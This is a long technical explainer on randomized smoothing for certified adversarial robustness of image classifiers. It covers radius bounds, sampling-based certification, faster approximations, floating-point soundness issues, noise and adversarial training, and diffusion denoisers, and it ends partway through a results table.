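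For a two-class linear classifier, the top-class probability at a distance D from the boundary is Φ(D/σ). The certified radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D, so the certificate is exact at every noise level.

### The earlier bounds

The earlier certificates give smaller radii because they compare the distributions of X and Y less precisely. In the form that Cohen and colleagues derive from the work of Lecuyer and colleagues, Gaussian noise satisfies the differential-privacy inequality, with its factor eᵃ and constant b, for a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ if

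σ = (‖δ‖/a) · √(2 ln(1.25/b)), with a ≤ 1,

and the prediction is safe if p_A > e²ᵃp_B + b(1 + eᵃ). The radius is the largest ‖δ‖ that meets both conditions for some choice of a and b. The inequality has to hold for every possible region at once, whatever its share of the votes, so it is loose for the particular region that matters. The limit a ≤ 1 also caps the radius at 0.57σ, even when p = 1.

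Li, Wang and colleagues used the Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order k. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and means a distance ‖δ‖ apart, it equals k‖δ‖²/(2σ²). Applying f to samples from both cannot increase the divergence, so the prediction is safe if this value is smaller than the divergence needed to change the leading class. The certified radius is the largest that any k gives. It has no fixed upper limit, but a single divergence value holds less information about the two distributions than the full comparison of densities in the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

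Rosenfeld and colleagues quote a related bound that works for any type of noise. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the Rényi divergence in the limit k → 1. For Gaussian noise, the bound gives a radius of σ√(−ln(4p(1 − p))). The table compares the radii from all four approaches, with p_B = 1 − p.

| p | Differential privacy | KL divergence | Rényi divergence | Neyman–Pearson |
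|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06σ | 0.20σ | 0.20σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.9 | 0.39σ | 1.01σ | 1.03σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 | 0.55σ | 1.80σ | 1.91σ | 2.33σ |
| 0.999 | 0.57σ | 2.35σ | 2.58σ | 3.09σ |

The Neyman–Pearson radius is about 20 to 25% longer than the Rényi radius throughout. Its advantage over the differential-privacy radius is far larger, and grows with p once p is high. With σ = 0.25, the differential-privacy formula cannot certify any image beyond a radius of 0.14, while Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 49% of their ImageNet test images with a certified radius of at least 0.5. *Position* (2025), a critical review of certified robustness, also ranks the worst-case approach as the best performing of the three main approaches.

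### Robustness beyond the certified radius

Tightness means that no radius larger than R can be proved from p alone, because beyond R some classifier with the same p fails. The classifier in use may not fail there. Its mistakes under noise are probably scattered over many small regions in different directions, whereas in the worst case they all lie on the far side of one flat boundary in the direction of the attack.

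The gap between the certified radius and the true robust radius can be arbitrarily large. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which f returns B on an interval centred on x and A everywhere else. If the interval is 1.23σ wide, B has probability 0.46 under the noise at x and less at any other point. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A everywhere, and no perturbation can change its answer. But A has probability only 0.54 at x, so the certified radius there is 0.1σ, and a slightly wider interval would make it even smaller.

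To see how large the gap is on a real network, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each image that it classified correctly with a certified radius R, they searched for an adversarial perturbation of length up to 1.5R, and then up to 2R. The search took 20 steps, each along a gradient averaged over 1,000 noisy copies. It succeeded for 17% of the images within 1.5R and for 53% within 2R. For about half the images, the certified radius is therefore at least half the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a better proof could at most double it.

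The other half is harder to interpret because the search was not especially strong. It maximised the average error of the network's scores rather than the quantity that decides the vote. Cohen and colleagues say that effective attacks on smoothed classifiers were outside the scope of their paper. They also computed their radii from sampled lower bounds on p, which makes R somewhat smaller than the theorem would allow.

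Delattre and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the smoothness of real networks. The worst-case f jumps from A to B at its boundary. If we use soft smoothing and know that the network's score for A can change by at most L per unit of distance, we can rule out this jump. The worst case is then a ramp, on which the score falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 1/L. With L = 4, σ = 0.12 and an average score of 0.9, the radius increases from 0.154 to 0.180.

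It is hard to find a value of L that is both provable and small. For a 110-layer network trained with noise of σ = 0.5, Delattre and colleagues estimated L near the test images at 19 by searching for the steepest change. A search can miss the steepest point, so this estimate cannot be used for a certificate. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a provable value, but for the same network it was about 10 billion, which is so large that the ramp is practically a jump again.

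## Computing a certificate from samples

Computing the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) requires the top-class probability p. For a neural network, p is an integral over a region of a space with perhaps 150,528 dimensions, and we can't compute it exactly because we can't write down the region's boundary. But we can estimate p by running f on n independent noisy copies of the input and counting how many it assigns to class A. This count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

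Cohen and colleagues gave two algorithms for this. PREDICT finds the class g(x), and CERTIFY finds a radius as well. Both take a failure probability α, usually 0.001, and may abstain (return no answer).

### PREDICT

PREDICT runs f on n noisy copies of x and counts the votes for the two leading classes, A and B. If A and B were equally likely, each of these votes would be a fair coin toss. PREDICT returns A, the class with more votes, if the probability of a split at least this uneven would then be at most α. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

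Suppose 100 copies of the cat photograph give 62 votes for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 8 for "fox". The probability that 92 fair coin flips split at least as unevenly as 62 to 30 is 0.0011, just above α = 0.001, so PREDICT abstains. With 1,000 copies and the same proportions, the probability is far below α and PREDICT returns "cat".

Prediction takes little compute. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, predicting from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds per image and gave an accuracy of 65%. PREDICT abstained on 12% of the images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

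An attacker can make PREDICT abstain far more often. The certificate guarantees only that A still has the most votes at x + δ, and an attacker may find a δ slightly shorter than R that leaves A just above half and B just below. The certificate still holds, but a small sample can't confirm that A is ahead. At 51% to 49%, PREDICT needs about 27,000 copies to have an even chance of answering. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a margin. The worst-case bound from the radius proof shows that A keeps at least 60% of the votes up to a distance of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)). For p = 0.9, this reduces the radius from 1.28σ to 1.03σ, and 1,000 copies are almost always enough within the smaller radius.

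### CERTIFY

CERTIFY has four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class, A, as a guess at g(x).
2. Run f on n new copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes k for A.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound q on the probability of A.
4. If q is above ½, return A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(q). Otherwise abstain.

With probability at least 1 − α, CERTIFY either abstains or returns a class and radius that are correct for g. A wrong guess in step 1 rarely leads to a wrong certificate. If the guessed class has a true share below ½, the bound in step 3 exceeds ½ with probability at most α, and CERTIFY abstains otherwise.

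Clopper and Pearson published the lower bound in 1934. It is the value q for which a coin with bias q gives k or more heads in n tosses with probability exactly α. If the true p were below q, a count of k or more would have had a probability below α. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same two-stage procedure for perceptual hashes, short codes that help software recognise altered copies of an image. It writes the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which statistical software can compute.

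The copies in step 2 have to be new because the bound is valid only for a class chosen without looking at them. Suppose f splits its votes exactly evenly between A and B, so any positive radius is false. If we fix A in advance, its bound exceeds ½ in at most a fraction α of runs. If we instead choose whichever class won the same 100,000 votes used to compute the bound, we issue a false certificate when either class's bound exceeds ½, and the failure probability can reach 2α.

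The calls to f must also be independent. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) gives the example of a function that returns 0 on its first million calls and 1 after that. CERTIFY would get 100,000 identical votes and report a large but meaningless radius.

### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose all n copies vote for A. A coin with bias q gives n heads in a row with probability qⁿ, so the lower bound solves qⁿ = α, which gives q = α^(1/n). The largest radius CERTIFY can return is therefore

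σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This holds even if f returns A everywhere, in which case the true radius is infinite. For α = 0.001, the bound is about 1 − 6.9/n. The table compares this case with one in which 90% of the copies vote for A, where the radius would be 1.28σ if we knew that p was exactly 0.9.

| Copies n | Bound, 90% agree | Radius, 90% agree | Bound, all agree | Radius, all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
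| 100 | 0.775 | 0.76σ | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 1.11σ | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 1.23σ | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 1.26σ | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

For an image with p near 0.9, using more than 10,000 copies barely increases the certified radius. Extra copies matter mainly when f gives almost every copy the same label, and even then the radius grows slowly. Even if every copy gets the same label, a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies and 5σ takes about 24 million.

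The ceiling on the certified radius causes a sudden drop in plots of certified accuracy. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the ceiling is 0.95. In one test by Voráček and Hein on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at that σ was 47% at a radius of 0.75 and zero at a radius of 1.

Increasing the confidence takes far fewer extra samples than increasing the radius. The failure probability α applies to each image separately, so with α = 0.001 we expect at most 0.5 false certificates on average among 500 certified images. To be 99.9% confident that all 500 certificates are correct, we can set α to 0.000002 for each image. With the same number of samples, this lowers the largest radius we can certify only from 3.81σ to 3.65σ.

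### The cost of sampling

In 2019, CERTIFY took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single graphics card, and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images for each classifier, which at that speed takes about 15 hours.

Certification is still slow on faster hardware because networks have grown too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image for a transformer network on a much newer data-centre card. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a compact network took 11.5 minutes.

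### Fewer samples with the same guarantee

Many users only need to know whether an image is robust at one chosen radius r, which means checking whether p exceeds Φ(r/σ). For r = σ this threshold is 0.841, and the Clopper–Pearson bound exceeds it if 40 copies all vote for A. For an image with p = 0.5, a small sample is also enough to show that p is too low. Only images with p close to the threshold need a large sample.

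We can't recompute the Clopper–Pearson bound after every copy and stop when it is good enough. Each bound fails with probability up to α, so checking repeatedly raises the chance that at least one fails. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain p with probability at least 1 − α, so we can stop at any time. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler betting on the votes. If the odds are fair for some assumed value of p, the probability that the gambler's money ever grows by a factor of 1/α is at most α. We can therefore reject any value of p for which the gambler's money has grown that much.

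*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence sequences to decide whether a prediction is robust at a fixed radius, and shows that the number of samples they need is optimal for the task. In tests by Lin and colleagues, this method reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy hardly changed. At a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, it was 45.6% with the confidence sequence and 45.4% with ordinary sampling.

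Voráček also gives a randomised version of the Clopper–Pearson interval. Vote counts are whole numbers, so the ordinary bound usually fails less often than α allows. Randomly adjusting between neighbouring counts raises the failure probability to exactly α and gives a strictly stronger certificate.

Binomial intervals are not designed for soft smoothing, which averages scores between 0 and 1, and *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses betting-based confidence sequences instead. The long radius formula needs upper bounds on the rival classes as well, and dividing α among 1,000 separate intervals makes each one wider. Delattre and colleagues group the classes to reduce this widening.

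*RRISE* (2026) describes two further ways to save samples. Input-specific budgets use fewer noisy copies for easy images, and incremental certification reuses information from one classifier when certifying a related one. All these methods still run f on noisy copies of the image at test time. A surrogate model trained to predict the vote counts avoids this. It took 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, but it has no formal guarantee, and preparing its training data took 180 to 190 hours.

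### ProxC: a guarantee on average

ProxC, a method from Zargarbashi and colleagues, replaces most of the sampling with a quick test, called a proxy. For each new image, it adds noise once, runs the network and accepts the prediction if the score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold λ. The difficulty is choosing λ so that the proxy rarely accepts a prediction that an attacker could change.

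Before deployment, ProxC runs the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive. A false approval is an image that ProxC approves but the full certificate refuses. ProxC picks the lowest λ at which false approvals are rare enough.

The limit on false approvals has to allow for attacks at test time. Approval depends on a noisy copy, so its probability changes gradually with the input, as a vote share does. The worst-case bound from the radius proof therefore applies, and a perturbation of length r can raise a probability from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). To keep false approvals under attack below 5% with r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, ProxC must keep them below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28) ≈ 2.7% on clean images. With 500 calibration images and a small correction for the finite sample, this permits 12 false approvals.

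The table gives the ImageNet results at this radius. The certified ratio is the share of images with an approved prediction, whether right or wrong. "Verification" refers to a deterministic certificate for a different network, which was designed to be certified this way.

| Method | Guarantee | Certified ratio | Certified accuracy | False approvals | Runs to certify | Runs including label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
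| Randomised smoothing | each input | 70.06% | 56.08% | – | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Verification | each input | – | 35.0% | – | 1 | 1 |
| ProxC alone | on average | 56.11% | 48.53% | 2.29% | 1 | 51 |
| ProxC with fallback | on average | 72.35% | – | 2.29% | 779 | 829 |

ProxC still uses a vote over 50 noisy copies to choose the label, so the full saving is a factor of 39, not 1,950. The fallback version runs the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. Its certified ratio is slightly above that of randomised smoothing because it includes the proxy's false approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues also list a newer deterministic network, LipNeXt, with a certified accuracy of 41.2% at the same radius. It is less accurate than ProxC here, but its guarantee covers every input.

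ProxC works best at small radii. At r = 0.5, its certified accuracy is 28.04%, compared with 47.62% for the full certificate, and the fallback version saves only about a quarter of the runs. At r = 0.75, it cannot find a usable threshold for this network.

With CERTIFY, the probability of a false certificate is at most α for every image, even one chosen by an attacker. With ProxC, by contrast, the proxy could approve a particular vulnerable image nearly every time, as long as such images are rare among those the system receives. The 5% is also a share of all inputs, not of approved ones. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, false approvals made up 2.8% of all images but about 6% of approved images. Among approved images of cats or deer, the figure was about 12%, compared with 4% for ships.

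The guarantee assumes that the clean images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. An attacker who can choose the original photograph as well as the alteration could break this assumption by submitting only cats and deer. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore suggest ProxC for jobs that can tolerate a known error rate, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

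### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing: a certificate for an approximation

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, a method from Lin and colleagues, runs the network once on the clean image instead of on many noisy copies. It computes the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the network's internal features change with each pixel, and treats the network as linear around x. Gaussian noise passed through a linear function stays Gaussian, so the method can approximate the distribution of the class scores under noise, also allowing for uncertainty in the last layer's weights. It replaces this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that is quick to sample. Finally, it draws 100,000 lists, counts how often class A has the highest probability, and computes the radius from that count using the Clopper–Pearson bound and the usual formula.

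This took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet. On the Raspberry Pi, it was up to 494 times faster than ordinary sampling. Lin and colleagues write that it preserves formal robustness guarantees, but their argument has a gap.

The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to the probability that produced the draws. Here the draws come from the Dirichlet distribution, so it bounds A's share in the approximation rather than p, A's share of the votes of f. More draws bring the bound closer to the approximate share, even if that share differs from p. For a valid certificate, we would need to prove that the approximation overestimates p by at most some known amount e, and subtract e from the bound before computing the radius. Even e = 0.01 would limit the radius to 2.33σ.

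The linear approximation is justified only for small noise. At σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector has length about 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet, and a network's behaviour at x is weak evidence of its behaviour that far away. In the earlier thin-slab example, the slab's class gets only 16% of the votes, but a linear approximation made inside the slab may not reflect its edges.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error from replacing the Gaussian scores with the Dirichlet distribution, but not on the error of the linear approximation. The bound assumes that the scores vary little under noise, contains a constant that the method does not compute, and is not used to calculate the radius.

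The results reported for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing suggest that its approximation error is large. The experiments used networks trained without noise, which tend to misclassify noisy copies. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, ordinary sampling certified the correct class at radius 0 for 8.4% of images, and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing did so for 85.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 67.0%. With 100,000 copies, ordinary sampling detects almost any majority above 50.5%. If both methods used the same network, as the experiment's description implies, then on at least 77% of the CIFAR-10 images the approximation found a clear majority for the right class where the actual votes had none.

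The radius theorem does not apply to the classifier defined by the approximation itself. The theorem requires the same function f at x and at x + δ, but the approximation changes with the input because the method computes a new Jacobian at each point. As it stands, the method gives a fast estimate of a radius, without a proof that the radius is safe.

### Rounding errors

Even ordinary sampling is sound only if the computer adds exact Gaussian noise, which it doesn't. A floating-point number has a limited number of binary digits, so the computer rounds the result of almost every addition. Voráček and Hein showed that these rounding errors can invalidate a certificate completely, even though in standard single precision they are only around 10⁻⁸, far smaller than typical noise with σ = 0.5.

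Their example has a single input value, x, and the number a = 210/255 ≈ 0.82. The function f subtracts a from its input, adds a back, and returns 1 if the result exactly equals the input. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer, a number made by adding noise to a nearly always passes this test. A number made by adding noise to 0 often loses its final digits to rounding, and passes only 46% of the time. With 100,000 copies and σ = 0.5, a simple bound certifies class 1 within 1.26 of a, and the Clopper–Pearson bound certifies it within 1.9. Both certificates are wrong, because the smoothed classifier returns 0 at x = 0, which is about 0.82 from a.

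The radius proof relies on a heavy overlap between the noise distributions around nearby inputs. Rounding can remove almost all of this overlap, because it makes the last digits of each noisy pixel value depend slightly on the original value. For one value, those digits may rule out the wrong original only 1% of the time. But if the same 1% chance applies independently to half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the probability that a noisy copy of one image could also have come from the other is 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million.

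Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Standard certification gives it a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Such a classifier can consist of ordinary network layers, so a dishonest company could use the method to pass a robustness test on images it already knows.

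Their repair relies on image files storing pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. It rounds each noisy pixel value to a whole number within a fixed range before passing it to f, and treats the rounding step and f together as the base classifier. Software can calculate the probability of each rounded value to any precision. The procedure therefore draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding value in a table, instead of adding floating-point noise to the pixel. It assumes only a source of fair random bits. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the probability that every value is an exact draw is above 0.999996, and the procedure can detect draws that may be inexact and count them against the certificate.

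In the one-value example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, safely below 0.82. The repair adds almost no time if all images share one set of noise vectors, taking 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 9.82. Drawing new noise for every image raises the time to 31.7 seconds. With shared noise, each certificate remains valid, but failures on different images are no longer independent.

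For ordinary networks, the repair hardly changes the results. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% without it. Voráček and Hein found no ordinary network with a substantially wrong certificate. They point out that this doesn't prove the standard procedure safe, and they recommend the repaired one for all images.

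## Making the base classifier accurate under noise

The radius theorem holds for any base classifier f, but the radius is useful only if f gives most noisy copies the right label. A network trained in the usual way doesn't, because the noisy copies lie far from all of its training images and training didn't determine its behaviour on them. Cohen and colleagues note that once σ is moderately high, the distributions of natural images and their noisy copies barely overlap.

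*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect by smoothing pretrained networks without changing them. A smoothed ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, classified only 12% of ImageNet test images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and zero at 1. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed ResNet-110 classified about 10% of images correctly, no better than guessing. The certificates for such a classifier are valid but of little use, because for most images CERTIFY either abstains or proves that a wrong label is stable.

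### Training on noisy images

The simplest remedy is to add fresh Gaussian noise to each image every time the network sees it in training, usually with the same σ as in smoothing. This minimises the average loss E[−log F_y(x + ε)], where F_y is the network's score for the right class y. It also limits the loss of the soft-smoothed classifier, −log E[F_y(x + ε)], which is never larger than the average loss because −log is convex. If the average loss on noisy copies of an image is 0.2, the average score for the right class is at least e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, which gives a certified radius of at least 0.91σ.

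With this training, Cohen and colleagues obtained the following results on ImageNet in 2019. Each column uses the σ that works best at that radius. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Accuracy without attack | 67% | 57% | 44% | 44% |
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

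Their own table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2, but with 100,000 copies that noise level cannot certify a radius above about 1.9.

Noise training does not help with every kind of data. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, analyse two-class problems, assuming that f learns to give each noisy point its most likely label. In effect, noise training blurs the class regions once and smoothing blurs them again. If one class occupies several balls that are far apart, each ball shrinks twice, and Pal and Sulam prove that the smoothed classifier is then more accurate on clean inputs if f was trained without noise.

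The result can reverse when regions of the same class lie close together, because the training noise fills the gaps between them. Suppose the data are spread evenly along a line, class 1 occupies the intervals from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 1.1, and class 0 has the rest. If smoothing uses uniform noise between −1 and 1, class 1 never gets more than 0.8/2 = 40% of the votes, so the smoothed classifier never returns it. Training f with uniform noise between −0.35 and 0.35 makes f return 1 everywhere from 0 to 1.1, including the gap. Class 1 now gets up to 55% of the votes, and the smoothed classifier is wrong only in the gap, over a length of 0.3 instead of 0.8. If the gap were 0.5 wide, this training noise would be too weak to fill it and would not help.

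Pal and Sulam also trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 at many noise levels between 0 and 1. Some training noise was always better than none, which suggests that real image classes resemble the closely packed case. The best training noise did not always equal the smoothing noise, although most researchers set the two equal. These results concern accuracy on clean images, which is an upper limit on certified accuracy.

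### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Noise training prepares f only for random changes. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial changes. SmoothAdv searches for changes that fool the smoothed classifier, rather than f itself as in ordinary adversarial training, and then trains f on noisy copies of the altered images.

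The search uses soft smoothing. It looks for a point x′ near x that maximises −log E[F_y(x′ + ε)], the loss of the average score. The weaker attack that Cohen and colleagues tried maximises E[−log F_y(x′ + ε)], the average of the losses. The two objectives can lead to different perturbations. Suppose one perturbation gives the right class a score of 0.9 on nine of ten noisy copies and 0.0001 on the tenth, while another gives it a score of 0.45 on every copy. The first has the higher average loss (1.02 against 0.80), because one confident mistake dominates the average. But the average score is 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so with two classes only the second changes the prediction.

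To estimate the gradient, SmoothAdv draws m noise vectors, runs the network on x′ plus each of them, and averages the m scores. It then differentiates the logarithm of this average by backpropagation. SmoothAdv moves x′ a few steps up the gradient, keeping it within a set distance of x, and trains f on x′ with the same m noise vectors added. Salman and colleagues used between 1 and 8 vectors in training and up to 128 when testing attacks. With a single vector, the attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on f. An estimator that needs only the network's outputs also gave a weak attack, probably because its estimates varied too much.

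The robustness guarantee still comes from CERTIFY, which treats the adversarially trained network like any other f. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% with the same network design. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1. Pretraining on ImageNet or adding unlabelled images brought the CIFAR-10 figure at radius 0.5 to about 63%. Allowing larger perturbations in training raised certified accuracy at large radii but lowered it at small ones.

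Salman and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. Under attack, these classifiers were less accurate than the SmoothAdv classifiers were certified to be. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy and certified accuracy is a lower limit, so the SmoothAdv classifiers are more robust rather than merely easier to certify. Applying ordinary adversarial training to f before smoothing gave noticeably worse certificates than SmoothAdv.

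Several later methods changed the training loss. Consistency regularisation, for example, penalises f for predictions that differ between noisy copies of the same image. But progress at small radii was slow. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) lists 57% as the best earlier certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, one percentage point above SmoothAdv.

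### Removing the noise first

Another approach keeps the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it, a network that tries to recover the clean image from a noisy one. Together they form the base classifier f, to which the radius theorem applies. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that smoothing adds, not the adversarial perturbation.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each σ. Denoisers usually learn to reproduce the original pixels as closely as possible, but a close reconstruction can still lose the detail that identifies the object. They therefore also trained denoisers to preserve the label the classifier gives the clean image. This requires the classifier's gradients, which a commercial service that returns only labels doesn't provide. For such services they used the gradients of other pretrained classifiers instead, and they applied the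 method to image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

The denoisers of 2020 were a poor substitute for retraining the classifier on noisy images. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, the denoiser raised the certified accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% without access to the classifier's gradients, while a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52%. At radius 1, certified accuracy was 14% with the denoiser and 39% with noise training.

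Diffusion models changed this. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. To learn this, it practises on mixtures of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · (standard Gaussian noise),

where α_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step number t rises, and it learns to estimate x from x_t. This is nearly the task that smoothing sets. Multiplying a noisy image x + ε by √α_t gives a mixture of exactly this form if

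σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

Carlini and colleagues solve this equation for t, scale the noisy image and pass it to an existing diffusion model. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.5 on the standard scale from 0 to 1 becomes σ = 1. The matching step then has α_t = ½. The same diffusion model works for every noise level, and neither it nor the classifier needs further training.

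Carlini and colleagues use the denoising model's first estimate of the clean image and skip the remaining steps, which saves hundreds of network runs per noisy copy and makes the classifier more accurate. They suggest that the first estimate already uses all the information the noisy image holds about x, and that each further step adds noise, which can only destroy information. The full process produces a sharper picture, but it also fills in what the missing parts show, and that interpretation should be left to the classifier.

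The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, again with the best σ at each radius. Carlini and colleagues include DRT, a training method for ensembles, in their comparison.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (2019) | 49% | 29% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 56% | 37% | 20% |
| Trained denoiser (2020) | 33% | 6% | – |
| DRT (2021) | 46.8% | 39.8% | 23.4% |
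| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1% | 38.1% | 13.1% |

At radius 1, the diffusion method reached 54.3% certified accuracy. Accuracy without attack also improved, to 82.8% for the classifier in the first column. Some of the gain comes from scale. The denoiser and classifier together have 857 million parameters and were trained on extra data, while most earlier results came from much smaller networks trained only on ImageNet.

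The advantage disappears at large radii, which need heavy noise. One likely cause is what *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning* calls hallucination: the denoiser produces a plausible image that no longer shows the original class. Using fewer samples may also contribute. With σ = 1, a radius of 3 requires p to be above 99.865%. Carlini and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, so CERTIFY could return this radius only if at most 3 votes (0.03%) were wrong. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, about 100 votes (0.1%) could be wrong.

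*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to identify denoised images that have lost their class through hallucination, and fine-tunes the classifier only on the others. It reports higher certified accuracy than earlier denoising methods at every radius on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In December 2025, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* still described diffusion denoising as the state of the art at small radii. Its test of the Carlini method on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5, gave certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.

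### One noise level for all radii

The rows and columns of best results above combine classifiers trained with different σ. In the 2019 table, for example, the 49% comes from a classifier with σ = 0.25 and the 12% from one with σ = 1. A user has to choose one σ before knowing how large an attack will be. The next table shows how much accuracy is lost by fixing σ, using the results in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* for the diffusion method on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies.

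| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros occur because sampling limits the certified radius to 3.20σ here. A larger σ raises this limit but makes more images unrecognisable. With σ = 1, the classifier is worse than with σ = 0.5 at every radius in the table except 2.

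The best σ also differs between images. An image with a bold outline may remain recognisable under heavy noise, while one that depends on fine texture may not. Choosing σ separately for each image could therefore help, but the ordinary proof requires a fixed σ. Some earlier methods worked around this by storing a region and its σ for every image they had already classified, which made each answer depend on previous inputs and prevented parallel processing.

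### Dual Randomized Smoothing

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Chenhao Sun, Yuhao Mao and Martin Vechev prove that σ only has to be constant near the image. Suppose the rule that chooses the noise level, σ(x), gives the same value σ₀ everywhere within a distance R_σ of the image x, and the classifier smoothed with σ₀ has certified radius R_c at x. Then the prediction is constant within the smaller of R_σ and R_c, because the method is the same as an ordinary smoothed classifier with noise level σ₀ within R_σ, and the usual certificate covers that classifier within R_c.

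Sun, Mao and Vechev compute the two radii in two stages. First, a network chooses one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, for each of many noisy copies of the image. The most common choice becomes σ, and CERTIFY gives R_σ. Then the main classifier labels new noisy copies made with that σ. The most common label becomes the prediction, and CERTIFY gives R_c.

The first stage uses a fixed noise level at least as large as any it can choose, so that its own ceiling does not limit the result. Each stage has a failure probability of α/2, which keeps the total at α. Splitting α reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877 with σ = 1, 100,000 copies and 99% of the votes.

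To train the first network, Sun, Mao and Vechev compute the certified radius R of each training image at each noise level, using only 100 noisy copies. They then convert the radii to target scores proportional to e^R. If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, the targets are 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, so a wrong choice carries a large penalty. For radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the targets are 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, so the choice hardly matters. Finally, they fine-tune the main classifier on images with noise added at the levels the first network selects.

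The closest earlier method is Multiscale, which tries noise levels in turn and uses the largest one that yields a certificate. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The first two rows use the diffusion method without fine-tuning, and Dual Randomized Smoothing chooses between their two noise levels.

| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
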